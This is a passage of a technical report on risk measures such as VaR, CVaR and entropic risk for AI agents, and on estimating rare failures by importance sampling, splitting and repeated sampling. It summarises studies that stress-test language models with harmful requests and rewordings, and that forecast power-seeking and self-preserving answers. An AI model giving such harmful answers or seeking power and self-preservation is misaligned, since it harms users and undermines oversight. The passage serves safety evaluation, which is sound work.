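| VaR at 0.5% | 10 | 100 | 0 | Medium-loss |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 20 | 20 | Medium-loss and large-loss |
| CVaR at 0.5% | 10 | 100 | 200 | Large-loss |
| Entropic measure, γ = 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.70 | 314 | Large-loss |
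| Worst case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Large-loss |

The large-loss policy looks safest by a factor of 100 when measured by violation probability, but 100 times as dangerous as the small-loss policy when measured by worst case. VaR at 5 per cent is zero for any policy with a violation probability below 5 per cent, so the large-loss policy's VaR would stay at zero even if its loss were a billion instead of 1,000.

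The entropic measure replaces each severity with an exponential before averaging, which gives large losses far more weight, and the coefficient γ controls how much more. Föllmer and Weber show that the measure approaches the expected loss as γ falls to zero and the worst case as γ grows without limit. For the large-loss policy, the measure is 1.72 with γ = 0.001, 314 with γ = 0.01 and 931 with γ = 0.1. Since γ multiplies the loss, its effect depends on the unit of loss. An analyst who switches from thousands of dollars to dollars has to divide γ by 1,000, or the same profile will get a very different score.

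### Why CVaR at 5 per cent ranks rare catastrophes as the mean does

The two 20s in the table follow from a general fact. Suppose the severity is zero for every acceptable trajectory, and the violation probability p is no higher than α. Sort the trajectories from worst to best and take the worst fraction α. This group includes every violation, because violations make up only the fraction p, and the remaining α − p consists of trajectories with zero severity. The group therefore accounts for the whole of the expected severity. Averaging within the group means dividing by its share of all trajectories, so

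CVaR(S) = E[S] / α, whenever p ≤ α

At α = 5 per cent, CVaR is 20 times the expected severity for every policy with a violation probability of 5 per cent or less, so it ranks these policies in the same order as expected severity does. For example, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion has an expected severity of 1 and a CVaR of 20.

Many people choose CVaR to give extra weight to disasters, but at the usual 5 per cent level it does not do this for rare disasters. CVaR is then just expected severity multiplied by 20, so a company that caps the CVaR of severity at $500 caps expected severity at $25.

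For example, the file agent's expected severity is $40, so the CVaR of its severity is $800. The $796 given earlier is the CVaR of the agent's whole loss, which is lower because it includes the $50 saved on ordinary nights. The equality is no longer exact if the loss function gives every trajectory a different score, but it stays close whenever the violations are much worse than everything else.

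A smaller α separates the policies again. At 0.5 per cent, the large-loss policy has twice the CVaR of the medium-loss policy, and at 0.1 per cent CVaR equals the worst case for all three. But α would have to be below one in a million to distinguish a one-in-a-million catastrophe from an even rarer and larger one with the same mean. Another remedy is to average the square of the severity, which doesn't require choosing an α. The expected square is 10 for the small-loss policy, 100 for the medium-loss policy and 1,000 for the large-loss policy. However, squaring is a strong claim about values, since it treats one loss of 1,000 as being as bad as 10,000 losses of 10.

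Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate CVaR without sorting the trajectories first. For a loss L,

CVaR(L) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(L − η, 0)] }

Here η is a trial threshold. The formula takes the average amount by which losses exceed η, divides it by α, and adds η. For the medium-loss policy at 5 per cent, a threshold of 50 gives 50 + 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 60. A threshold of 0 gives 0 + 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20, and a threshold of −10 gives 210. The minimum is 20, and the threshold that produces it, 0, is the policy's VaR. A single minimization therefore gives both figures, and an optimizer can adjust the policy and the threshold at the same time.

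The formula is also correct when many trajectories have the same loss. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such ties, which are common in finite lists of scenarios. Duffey prints a simpler estimator, the average of all runs with a loss at or above the 95th percentile. For the file agent, that percentile is −$50, because 99 per cent of nights end with that loss. The printed estimator therefore averages over every night and gives −$7.70 instead of $796. Duffey's published results seem to come from a better calculation, because the CVaR of 47.4 he reports for his aggressive policy matches the exact average of the worst 5 per cent, whereas the printed formula would give about 46.8.

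### The coherence axioms

Instead of judging functionals by examples, mathematicians list properties that a good one should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called a measure that satisfies all of them *coherent*. In terms of losses, for a functional ρ:

1. *Monotonicity:* if L₁ is never larger than L₂ in any scenario, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
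2. *Translation invariance:* adding a certain loss c to every scenario adds c to the risk, so ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.
3. *Positive homogeneity:* multiplying every loss by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ.
4. *Subadditivity:* the risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

The second axiom reflects the theory's origin in banking. A bank's risk is the amount of money it has to add to make its position acceptable, so each dollar it adds reduces its risk by a dollar. This makes sense for an agent that loses money, but less sense for one that escapes its developer's control, because no reserve fund would make that acceptable.

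VaR violates the fourth axiom. Suppose a company runs two independent systems, each with a 4 per cent chance of losing 100. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent.

| Functional | Each system alone | Sum of the two | Both systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

If the company requires a VaR of zero, it will approve each system when considered separately but reject the two together. A department could also get a risky system approved by dividing it in two. A 5 per cent limit on violation probability has the same weakness, since the probability is 4 per cent for each system and 7.84 per cent for the pair. A company that approves agents one at a time therefore also needs a limit for all of them together.

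CVaR is coherent, so a company can add up its agents' CVaRs to get an upper bound on the CVaR of the whole group, however strongly their failures are correlated. If the two systems always failed together, their joint CVaR would be exactly 160. CVaR also differs between the two models of failures at 100 customer sites, although both models give the same expected number of failures. The average number of failures in the worst 5 per cent of rollouts is about 5.5 if failures are pure chance and about 23 if the agent may have a hidden defect.

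There is also a connection with the sets of probability distributions that Gilboa and Schmeidler used. Under mild technical conditions, a coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of distributions. For CVaR, as Föllmer and Weber explain, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each scenario by at most 1/α. At 5 per cent, the probability of a disaster can rise up to twentyfold:

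| Policy | Original probability | Highest probability in the set | Expected loss at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Medium-loss | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Large-loss | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

CVaR can therefore serve as an allowance for errors in the scenario generator, even for someone who is not averse to risk. But the allowance is the same for every scenario, and estimates of rare catastrophes are probably much less reliable than estimates of everyday mistakes. CVaR also offers no protection against scenarios that the generator omits, because multiplying their assigned probability of zero by twenty still gives zero.

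Föllmer and Weber find positive homogeneity less convincing than the other axioms. It implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable if a bank makes it a million times larger, even though the bank may be unable to absorb the loss. They prefer the wider class of *convex* measures, which requires only that the risk of a blend of two positions be no greater than the same weighted average of their individual risks.

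The entropic measure is convex but not coherent, because it is not subadditive. With γ = 0.01, the medium-loss policy has a risk of 1.70. Two independent copies have a risk of 3.41, which is the sum of their separate risks before rounding. Two copies that always fail together have a risk of 6.19, which is more than that sum. This extra risk is arguably an advantage of the measure for a company that runs many copies of one model, because a shared failure can do damage that separate failures would not.

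No measure based only on the outcome profile has every desirable property. VaR is robust to errors in the extreme tail, but only because it doesn't depend on how large the extreme losses are. CVaR is designed to account for the size of those losses, so the same errors affect it. If an analyst mistakenly adds a 0.01 per cent chance of losing a million, CVaR at 5 per cent rises by about 2,000, while VaR usually doesn't change.

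### Whether expected loss is enough

Some decision theorists would say that the row of equal means is the right answer and the rest of the table is unnecessary. In the standard theory, an assessor finds a person's utilities by asking them to choose between gambles. If the person is indifferent between a 10 per cent chance of a mild outcome and a 0.1 per cent chance of a terrible one, the terrible outcome is assigned a loss 100 times as large as the mild one. Calling the terrible gamble riskier would then contradict the person's indifference. The losses also already reflect the person's attitude to risk, so applying CVaR to them counts risk aversion twice.

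This is a good objection when the losses are disutilities, but it doesn't apply when they are dollars or deaths, because nobody derived those figures from choices between gambles. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million can reasonably consider that loss more than 100 times as bad as losing $10,000.

The entropic measure can be expressed in terms of expected utility. Applied to money, it gives the sure loss that a person with an exponential utility function would consider as bad as the gamble, so choosing γ amounts to choosing that utility function. Föllmer and Weber cite a classical result of Bruno de Finetti, which implies that the entropic measures, with the plain mean as a limiting case, are the only translation-invariant measures that give such an equivalent sure loss for some utility function. CVaR therefore isn't expected utility in another form, and its defenders need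 an argument that doesn't rely on that equivalence.

The philosopher Lara Buchak offered one in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person can care about how good and bad outcomes are spread over the possibilities, separately from how much each outcome matters. Her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a function r that turns the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into a weight. For a policy with a probability p of a disutility L, and no loss otherwise, the risk-weighted loss is

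L × (1 − r(1 − p))

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the risk-weighted loss is the expected loss pL. If r(q) = q², the chance of avoiding the loss gets less weight, and the three policies have risk-weighted losses of 1.90, 1.99 and 1.999. The large-loss policy is now the worst, but by very little. For small p, the risk-weighted loss is close to pL times the slope of r at 1, so rare catastrophes again rank almost as they do by expected loss. CVaR has the same mathematical form, with a slope of 1/α.

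The ranking changes clearly only if r is extremely steep near certainty. With r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q), the risk-weighted losses are 3.2, 10 and 31.6. Someone who wants rare catastrophes to dominate the result must therefore hold that the step from certain safety to a tiny chance of disaster matters far more than a step of the same size elsewhere, which is a stronger view than general risk aversion.

Institutions have another reason not to rely on expected loss alone, which is that calculating it requires a single utility function. A regulator acts for many people who disagree and who may bear the loss without sharing in the benefit. A limit on violation probability, or on both violation probability and CVaR as in Duffey's scheme, gives those people an assurance that doesn't depend on how highly the company values its own gains. An auditor can also check whether a limit is met without knowing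 anyone's attitude to risk.

A supporter of expected utility can accept most of this. Limits may be justified by their consequences, since they are easy to enforce and hard to argue around. But an expected-utility calculation would also count the lives lost when a limit rules out a policy that barely exceeds it. The disagreement is therefore strongest for an individual whose utilities are known. For a company or regulator that measures losses in dollars, expected loss leaves out something that nearly everyone agrees should count.

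### Heavy tails and infinite expected losses

Some outcome profiles, unlike those of the three policies, have no largest possible loss, and a few of the functionals do not work for them. A profile has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. In a *power law*, for example, the probability of a loss above x is 1/xᵃ for every x above 1, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail.

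| Exponent a | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | VaR at 5% | Expected loss | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 4.5 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | 15 | 11 | 168 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 | Infinite | Infinite |

With a = 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times less likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average, and the average is infinite. CVaR also requires a finite average, so it is infinite too. The entropic measure is infinite for all three exponents, because the exponential grows faster than any power law shrinks. VaR and the violation probability remain finite.

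Expected loss cannot rank two policies if it is infinite for both. For example, if one policy has a 10 per cent chance of a loss from the a = 1 profile and another has a one-in-a-million chance, both have infinite expected losses, although almost anyone would choose the second.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that this can happen in a reasonable model of climate policy. Because evidence is limited, nobody knows exactly how spread out the possible temperatures are. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with heavier tails than any single spread would give. Weitzman combined this distribution with a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In this model, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

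Much the same argument applies outside climate, to an evaluator who has little data on how badly an agent could fail. Averaging over models of the agent can produce a heavy tail that no individual model has. But the infinite expected loss also depends on the loss function. If the worst possible outcome has a finite loss, the expected loss is finite whatever the probabilities are.

Many analysts therefore cap the loss. For the power law with a = 1, the expected loss is 7.9 with a cap at 1,000, 14.8 with a cap at a million, and 21.7 with a cap at a billion, so the choice of cap has only a moderate effect. With a = 0.5, the same three caps give about 62, 2,000 and 63,000, so the cap largely determines the result.

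A cap can also reverse a ranking. If an analyst caps losses at 100, the expected severity of the small-loss and medium-loss policies stays at 1, but the expected severity of the large-loss policy falls to 0.1. A company applies such a cap in practice when it counts only its own losses. If losses are measured in thousands of dollars, a company with $100,000 in assets can lose at most 100, and its customers bear the other 900 of the large loss. The large-loss policy then looks ten times safer than the others to the company's owners.

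Some caps describe real limits. An accident cannot kill more people than are alive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scale measures severity as the share of the future's value that is lost, so extinction scores 1. Such a cap makes the expected loss finite, but the expected loss may still depend mostly on the probability of reaching the cap, for which there is the least evidence. Reporting the result under several caps shows readers whether it depends mostly on that probability.

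### When CVaR changes its ranking over time

A company that uses CVaR to choose a plan may want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a server has a 10 per cent chance of needing an emergency repair tonight. An agent can repair the server while it is running, with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10, or restart it first, with a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 90. The company must tell the agent which method to use.

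| | Repair while running | Restart first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, in the afternoon | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expected loss, once the emergency has begun | 1 | 0.9 |
| CVaR at 5%, in the afternoon | 2 | 1.8 |
| CVaR at 5%, once the emergency has begun | 10 | 18 |

In the afternoon, restarting has the lower CVaR. Once the emergency has begun, repairing the server while it is running has the lower CVaR, although the company knew all along that the choice would matter only in an emergency. In the afternoon, each option has less than a 5 per cent chance of a loss, so by the rare-event result CVaR ranks them by expected loss. In an emergency, repairing the running server has a 10 per cent chance of a loss, so every trajectory in the worst 5 per cent has a loss of exactly 10.

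This reversal is called *time inconsistency*. It also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which is better. In this example, the third outcome is a night without an emergency. Supporters of expected utility regard such reversals as evidence against CVaR, and Buchak's rule produces them too.

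The simplest remedy is to choose the whole policy in advance and keep to it. This fits the definition of risk used here, since a policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation. It is harder to combine with a control system like Duffey's, which re-evaluates the candidate policies at each decision point.

In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) argue that risk over several periods raises new questions, partly because new information arrives between periods. They present special cases that an analyst can calculate recursively and discuss how to extend CVaR to several periods. In a recursive version of CVaR, the analyst starts with the last stage and treats its CVaR as the loss for the stage before. In the repair example, this gives 10 for repairing the running server and 18 for restarting, both in the afternoon and during the emergency,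 so the ranking stays the same.

The recursive version can be extremely cautious, because it allows probabilities to rise twentyfold at each stage. Suppose a loss of 1,000 occurs only if two independent safeguards fail one after the other, each with a probability of 1 per cent. The expected loss is 0.1 and the ordinary CVaR is 2, but the recursive CVaR is 40, which is 400 times the expected loss. A third such safeguard would raise that ratio to 8,000.

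The expected loss and the entropic measure don't have this problem, because an analyst can calculate them stage by stage without changing the result. With γ = 0.01, the entropic measure is lower for repairing the running server at both times. A fixed limit on the violation probability can still lead to a reversal with these measures. The violation probability of repairing the running server is 1 per cent in the afternoon and 10 per cent during the emergency, so an institution with a 5 per cent limit would approve the method and then forbid it when it was needed. The institution therefore has to specify when the limit applies.

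### CVaR as a training target

The functionals described so far measure a finished policy, but a developer can also train a model to improve one of them. Developers usually adjust a language model to people's preferences with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to get a high average reward without moving too far from its starting point. A model can get a high average reward and still give a few very harmful responses. An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, replaced the average with the CVaR of the reward, which is the average over the worst fraction α of responses, but it needs a separate model for every α.

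*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a single model that takes α as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining it. A small added network converts α into adjustments to some of the model's parameters. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the modification added about 1 per cent to its parameters and 8 per cent to its training time. Liu and colleagues trained it with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the levels in between.

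One of the three tasks was to avoid harmful responses in 19 categories. A separate model scored the harm, and higher scores in the table mean safer responses.

| Model | Average score, worst 20% of responses | Average score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
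| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained for the level being tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Single model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

A model trained for α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, did much worse on its worst fifth of responses than the models trained for small α. The adjustable model scored within 0.04 points of the specialized ones, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.2 between training runs. A larger language model, used as a judge, preferred the specialized models' responses in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons.

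On this task, however, the adjustment brought little benefit, because the model trained only for α = 0.1 did almost as well at every level. Caution seemed to lower scores more on a task of writing positive film reviews. At α = 0.8, the same model scored 0.79 there and the adjustable one scored 0.90, but scores on that task varied by 0.2 or more between runs.

These results do not demonstrate control over rare catastrophes. The smallest fraction tested in the main experiments was the worst tenth of responses, and the theoretical guarantee covers only values of α between the smallest and largest used in training. If one response in 10,000 is disastrous, such responses make up only a thousandth of the worst tenth.

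The training target also takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts always produce a harm of 100 and the others never produce any. Each prompt then has a fixed harm, so the averaged CVaR is 1 for every α, the same as the mean. The CVaR of the whole outcome profile at 5 per cent would be 20. Training on this target therefore discourages occasional bad responses to an ordinary prompt, but puts no extra weight on rare prompts that reliably produce bad ones.

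Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their harm scores come mainly from other models, which training can exploit, and that they have no rule for choosing α. They note that people in other fields usually take α from regulation or try several values. They also warn that a user could make a model less careful by choosing a large α, and they recommend restricting the range of α in medicine, law and emergency response.

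Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, applied CVaR without any retraining. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and their method steers these steps towards a lower cost. The cost is a mixture of the mean and CVaR:

(1 − λ) × expected cost + λ × CVaR

Setting λ to 0 gives the mean, and setting it to 1 gives CVaR. Liang and Yu used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to reduce the task to a search for the best threshold η. Once η is fixed, existing steering methods can solve the remaining problem. Liang and Yu's method improved tail outcomes on artificial data and on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, while the average cost stayed competitive.

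If the only costs come from violations with probability below α, the mixture equals the expected cost multiplied by 1 − λ + λ/α. This factor is the same for every policy, so the medium-loss and large-loss policies stay tied for any λ. The guarantees for the threshold search also assume that the cost has known upper and lower bounds, so a developer whose costs follow a power law would have to cap them first.

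## Estimating the measure when bad outcomes are rare

The small-loss, medium-loss and large-loss policies came with their probabilities. For a real agent, an evaluator has to estimate them, usually from N simulated runs of the kind described earlier, a method known as *Monte Carlo* simulation. If k runs are violations, the estimated violation probability is k/N. For CVaR, let Lᵢ be the loss in run i and η the 95th percentile of the recorded losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula then becomes

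estimated CVaR = η + (1/(αN)) × Σ max(Lᵢ − η, 0)

where the sum covers all N runs.

Suppose evaluators test the file agent on 1,000 simulated nights. Its true violation probability is 0.1 per cent and the CVaR of its severity is $800, but the test may give very different figures:

| Violations in 1,000 nights | Chance of this result | Estimated violation probability | Estimated CVaR of severity |
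|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1% | $800 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% | $1,600 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.3% or more | $2,400 or more |

Evaluators therefore report a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 per cent of tests. Duffey's default method is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws N runs at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. The evaluator does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. When N is modest, Duffey also allows the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for violation probabilities. Both come from the mathematics of coin tosses.

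The bootstrap works well in his 20-step example, where 200,000 runs of the aggressive policy produced about 15,600 violations and an interval from 7.70 to 7.92 per cent. It fails when a test has no violations, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. This can happen even when N is large. If the true rate is one in a million, 200,000 runs have an 82 per cent chance of producing no violations. The choice of interval method should therefore depend on the number of violations, not on N.

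### The rule of three

A test with no violations still provides an upper bound. If the violation probability is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is known as the *rule of three*. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a test with no bad outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/N instead, because it divides the 5 per cent between its two ends.

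After 200 clean nights, the bound for the file agent is 1.5 per cent, which is 15 times its true rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs, or almost six years on one machine at a minute per run. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the accident rate of human drivers at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to cover 200 million miles without an accident to support the claim that its accident rate is no higher.

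A good agent can also fail such a test by bad luck. If an agent's true rate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the required limit, it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation in 3 million runs. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/N. Estimating a rate takes many more runs than bounding it. To get within 10 per cent of the true value, an evaluator needs to observe roughly 400 violations, which takes about 400 million runs if the rate is one in a million.

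A clean test of N runs, however large N is, bounds severity only if there is a largest possible loss M. The expected severity is then at most 3M/N, and the CVaR at 5 per cent is at most 60M/N. For the file agent, with M at $40,000, these bounds are $600 and $12,000 after 200 clean nights.

All of this assumes independent runs and a scenario generator that resembles real use.

### Importance sampling

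Evaluators can learn more from each run by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. This is *importance sampling*. They draw worlds from a new source Q instead of the declared generator P, and they weight each run by the ratio of the two probabilities:

estimated violation probability = (1/N) × Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = P(ωᵢ)/Q(ωᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the world in run i, and vᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

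Suppose a well-kept server has a broken link on one night in 10,000. The file agent destroys customer records on half of those nights and never on others, so the violation probability is 0.00005. A test of 1,000 ordinary nights would probably show no violations. The evaluators instead put a broken link in half of their 1,000 runs. They see about 250 violations, each weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.000045 to 0.000055. Ordinary sampling would need about 6.7 million runs for the same precision.

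The method can fail badly if the new source misses a kind of failure. Suppose the server's clock also jumps ahead by a year on 2 nights in 10,000. Every file then looks old, and the agent always destroys the records. The true violation probability is now 0.00025, but the evaluators don't know about the clock. Their estimate depends on where the other half of the runs comes from:

| The other half of the 1,000 runs | Estimate | How often |
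|---|---|---|
| Nights with a correct clock | 0.00005 | Nearly always |
| Nights from the declared generator, none with a clock fault | 0.00005 | 90% of tests |
| Nights from the declared generator, one with a clock fault | 0.002 | 9% of tests |

If the source never includes a clock fault, the estimate is five times too low no matter how many runs the evaluators do. Drawing the other half from the declared generator makes the estimate correct on average over many tests. But most evaluators run one test, and nine times out of ten they would get the low estimate with a narrow interval around it.

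Arief and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical case. X follows the standard bell curve, and a failure occurs if X is at least γ or at most −kγ. The evaluator samples from a bell curve centred on γ instead. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true failure probability is about 0.0014, mostly from values below −3. The shifted curve produces such a value only about once in 800 billion draws, so the estimate is almost always about 0.00003, or 44 times too low. The apparent error stays small, so the usual diagnostic checks don't detect the problem.

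*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The system is more likely to sample posts with high risk scores, and it weights the sample to correct for this. It also gives every post, including those without a score, at least a small chance of selection. This removes the first kind of error in the table, but a rare violation with a low risk score can still be missing from any one day's sample.

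*Multilevel splitting* is another way to estimate rare failures, by breaking a failure into more common steps. If a one-in-a-million failure requires a run to pass six thresholds, and a tenth of the runs that reach each threshold pass it, the evaluator can estimate each fraction from a modest number of runs and multiply the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a version of this to estimate how often very small language models choose a particular next word, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest words, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the word, so its estimate was zero.

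Parulekar and Liu also found that their method usually did better when underestimates and overestimates were considered about equally bad. Another method, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were considered much worse, as they might be in a safety audit.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Importance sampling suits language models because a model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so an evaluator with access to the model can calculate the weights. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmful answers. They began with ordinary sampling on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. None included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get round a model's safety training.

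Five openly available models answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness in word choice. They also answered each request once without randomness, always choosing the most likely next word. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try without randomness | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
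| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that the model answered harmfully at least once, not the rate of harmful answers. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries on average, 10,000 tries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore compatible with very low rates for most requests. The result does show that one try per request misses most of the requests the model will sometimes answer harmfully.

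Angell and colleagues estimated the rates with fewer answers by sampling from altered versions of each model that gave harmful answers more readily. They kept these versions close enough to the original to keep the weights manageable, and made sure the versions could still give every answer the original could. Estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions.

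The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. If ordinary sampling finds one harmful answer in 10,000, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so a wide range of estimates would agree with it. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. The comparison therefore supports estimates down to roughly one in 10,000, but provides little evidence about the much lower estimates the method also produces.

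These estimates measure probability, not severity. The judge rates how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, but the final label is either harmful or not harmful, so usable advice on posting fake reviews of a rival bar counts as much as usable advice on poisoning a neighbour's dog. The weighted sum could include severity if vᵢ were replaced with a severity score. But an altered model that readily gives mildly harmful answers may almost never give the worst ones, and the estimate would then be too low for the same reason as in the clock example.

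### From a small test to a large deployment

The rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request is a poor guide to deployment, because users word the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them better at drawing out harmful answers. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's rate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. In a check on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B was given each wording 100 times. It gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the originals and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings.

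They then tried to predict the risk from unseen requests. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose harmful-answer rate is at most τ. If n new requests come independently from the same distribution, then

P(at least one has a rate above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one request in 1,000 has a rate above 10 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will too. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings and reliably predicted the results for the other 70 per cent. However, their description suggests that they split the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every unseen request was another version of one in the evaluation set, which is an easier test than predicting results for requests on new subjects.

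This calculation also cannot predict a request worse than any in the evaluation set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to such requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values, assuming that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

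Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a p of 0.1 per cent, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 per cent. Then −ln p falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of one third gives 3.1, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is about 4.6 per cent. A further fall of one third gives a forecast of about 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28 per cent must have been off by an average factor of more than 3,000. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The forecasts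 were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions from developers. Their forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

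The two methods complement each other. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, because estimating the rate of all harmful answers by repeated sampling took too much compute. Angell and colleagues' method estimates that rate with less compute, and Jones's method can then extrapolate it. Both methods use yes-or-no labels, so neither forecasts how severe the failures would be. Jones and colleagues also tested only changes in the number of queries, not in the kind of query, while real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

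### Errors by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether each run was a violation. Evaluators often use a language model for this, and its errors can completely hide a rare event. Let r be the share of violations that the judge catches and f its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly flags. Then

share of runs flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a policy's true violation probability is 0.01 per cent, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable runs. The judge flags 1.01 per cent of runs, about 100 times the true rate, and 99 per cent of the flags are false alarms. If another policy has no violations, the judge flags 1 per cent of its runs, so the two policies look almost the same. Dobi and colleagues give a milder example, in which the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1 per cent and about half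 of all flags are false.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is realistic. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), two checks of 200 trials found 3 and 1 false positives. The paper treats these errors as negligible, which is reasonable because it reports a rate of about 11 per cent. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same errors would make the result useless.

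If the evaluator knows r and f, rearranging the formula gives a correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

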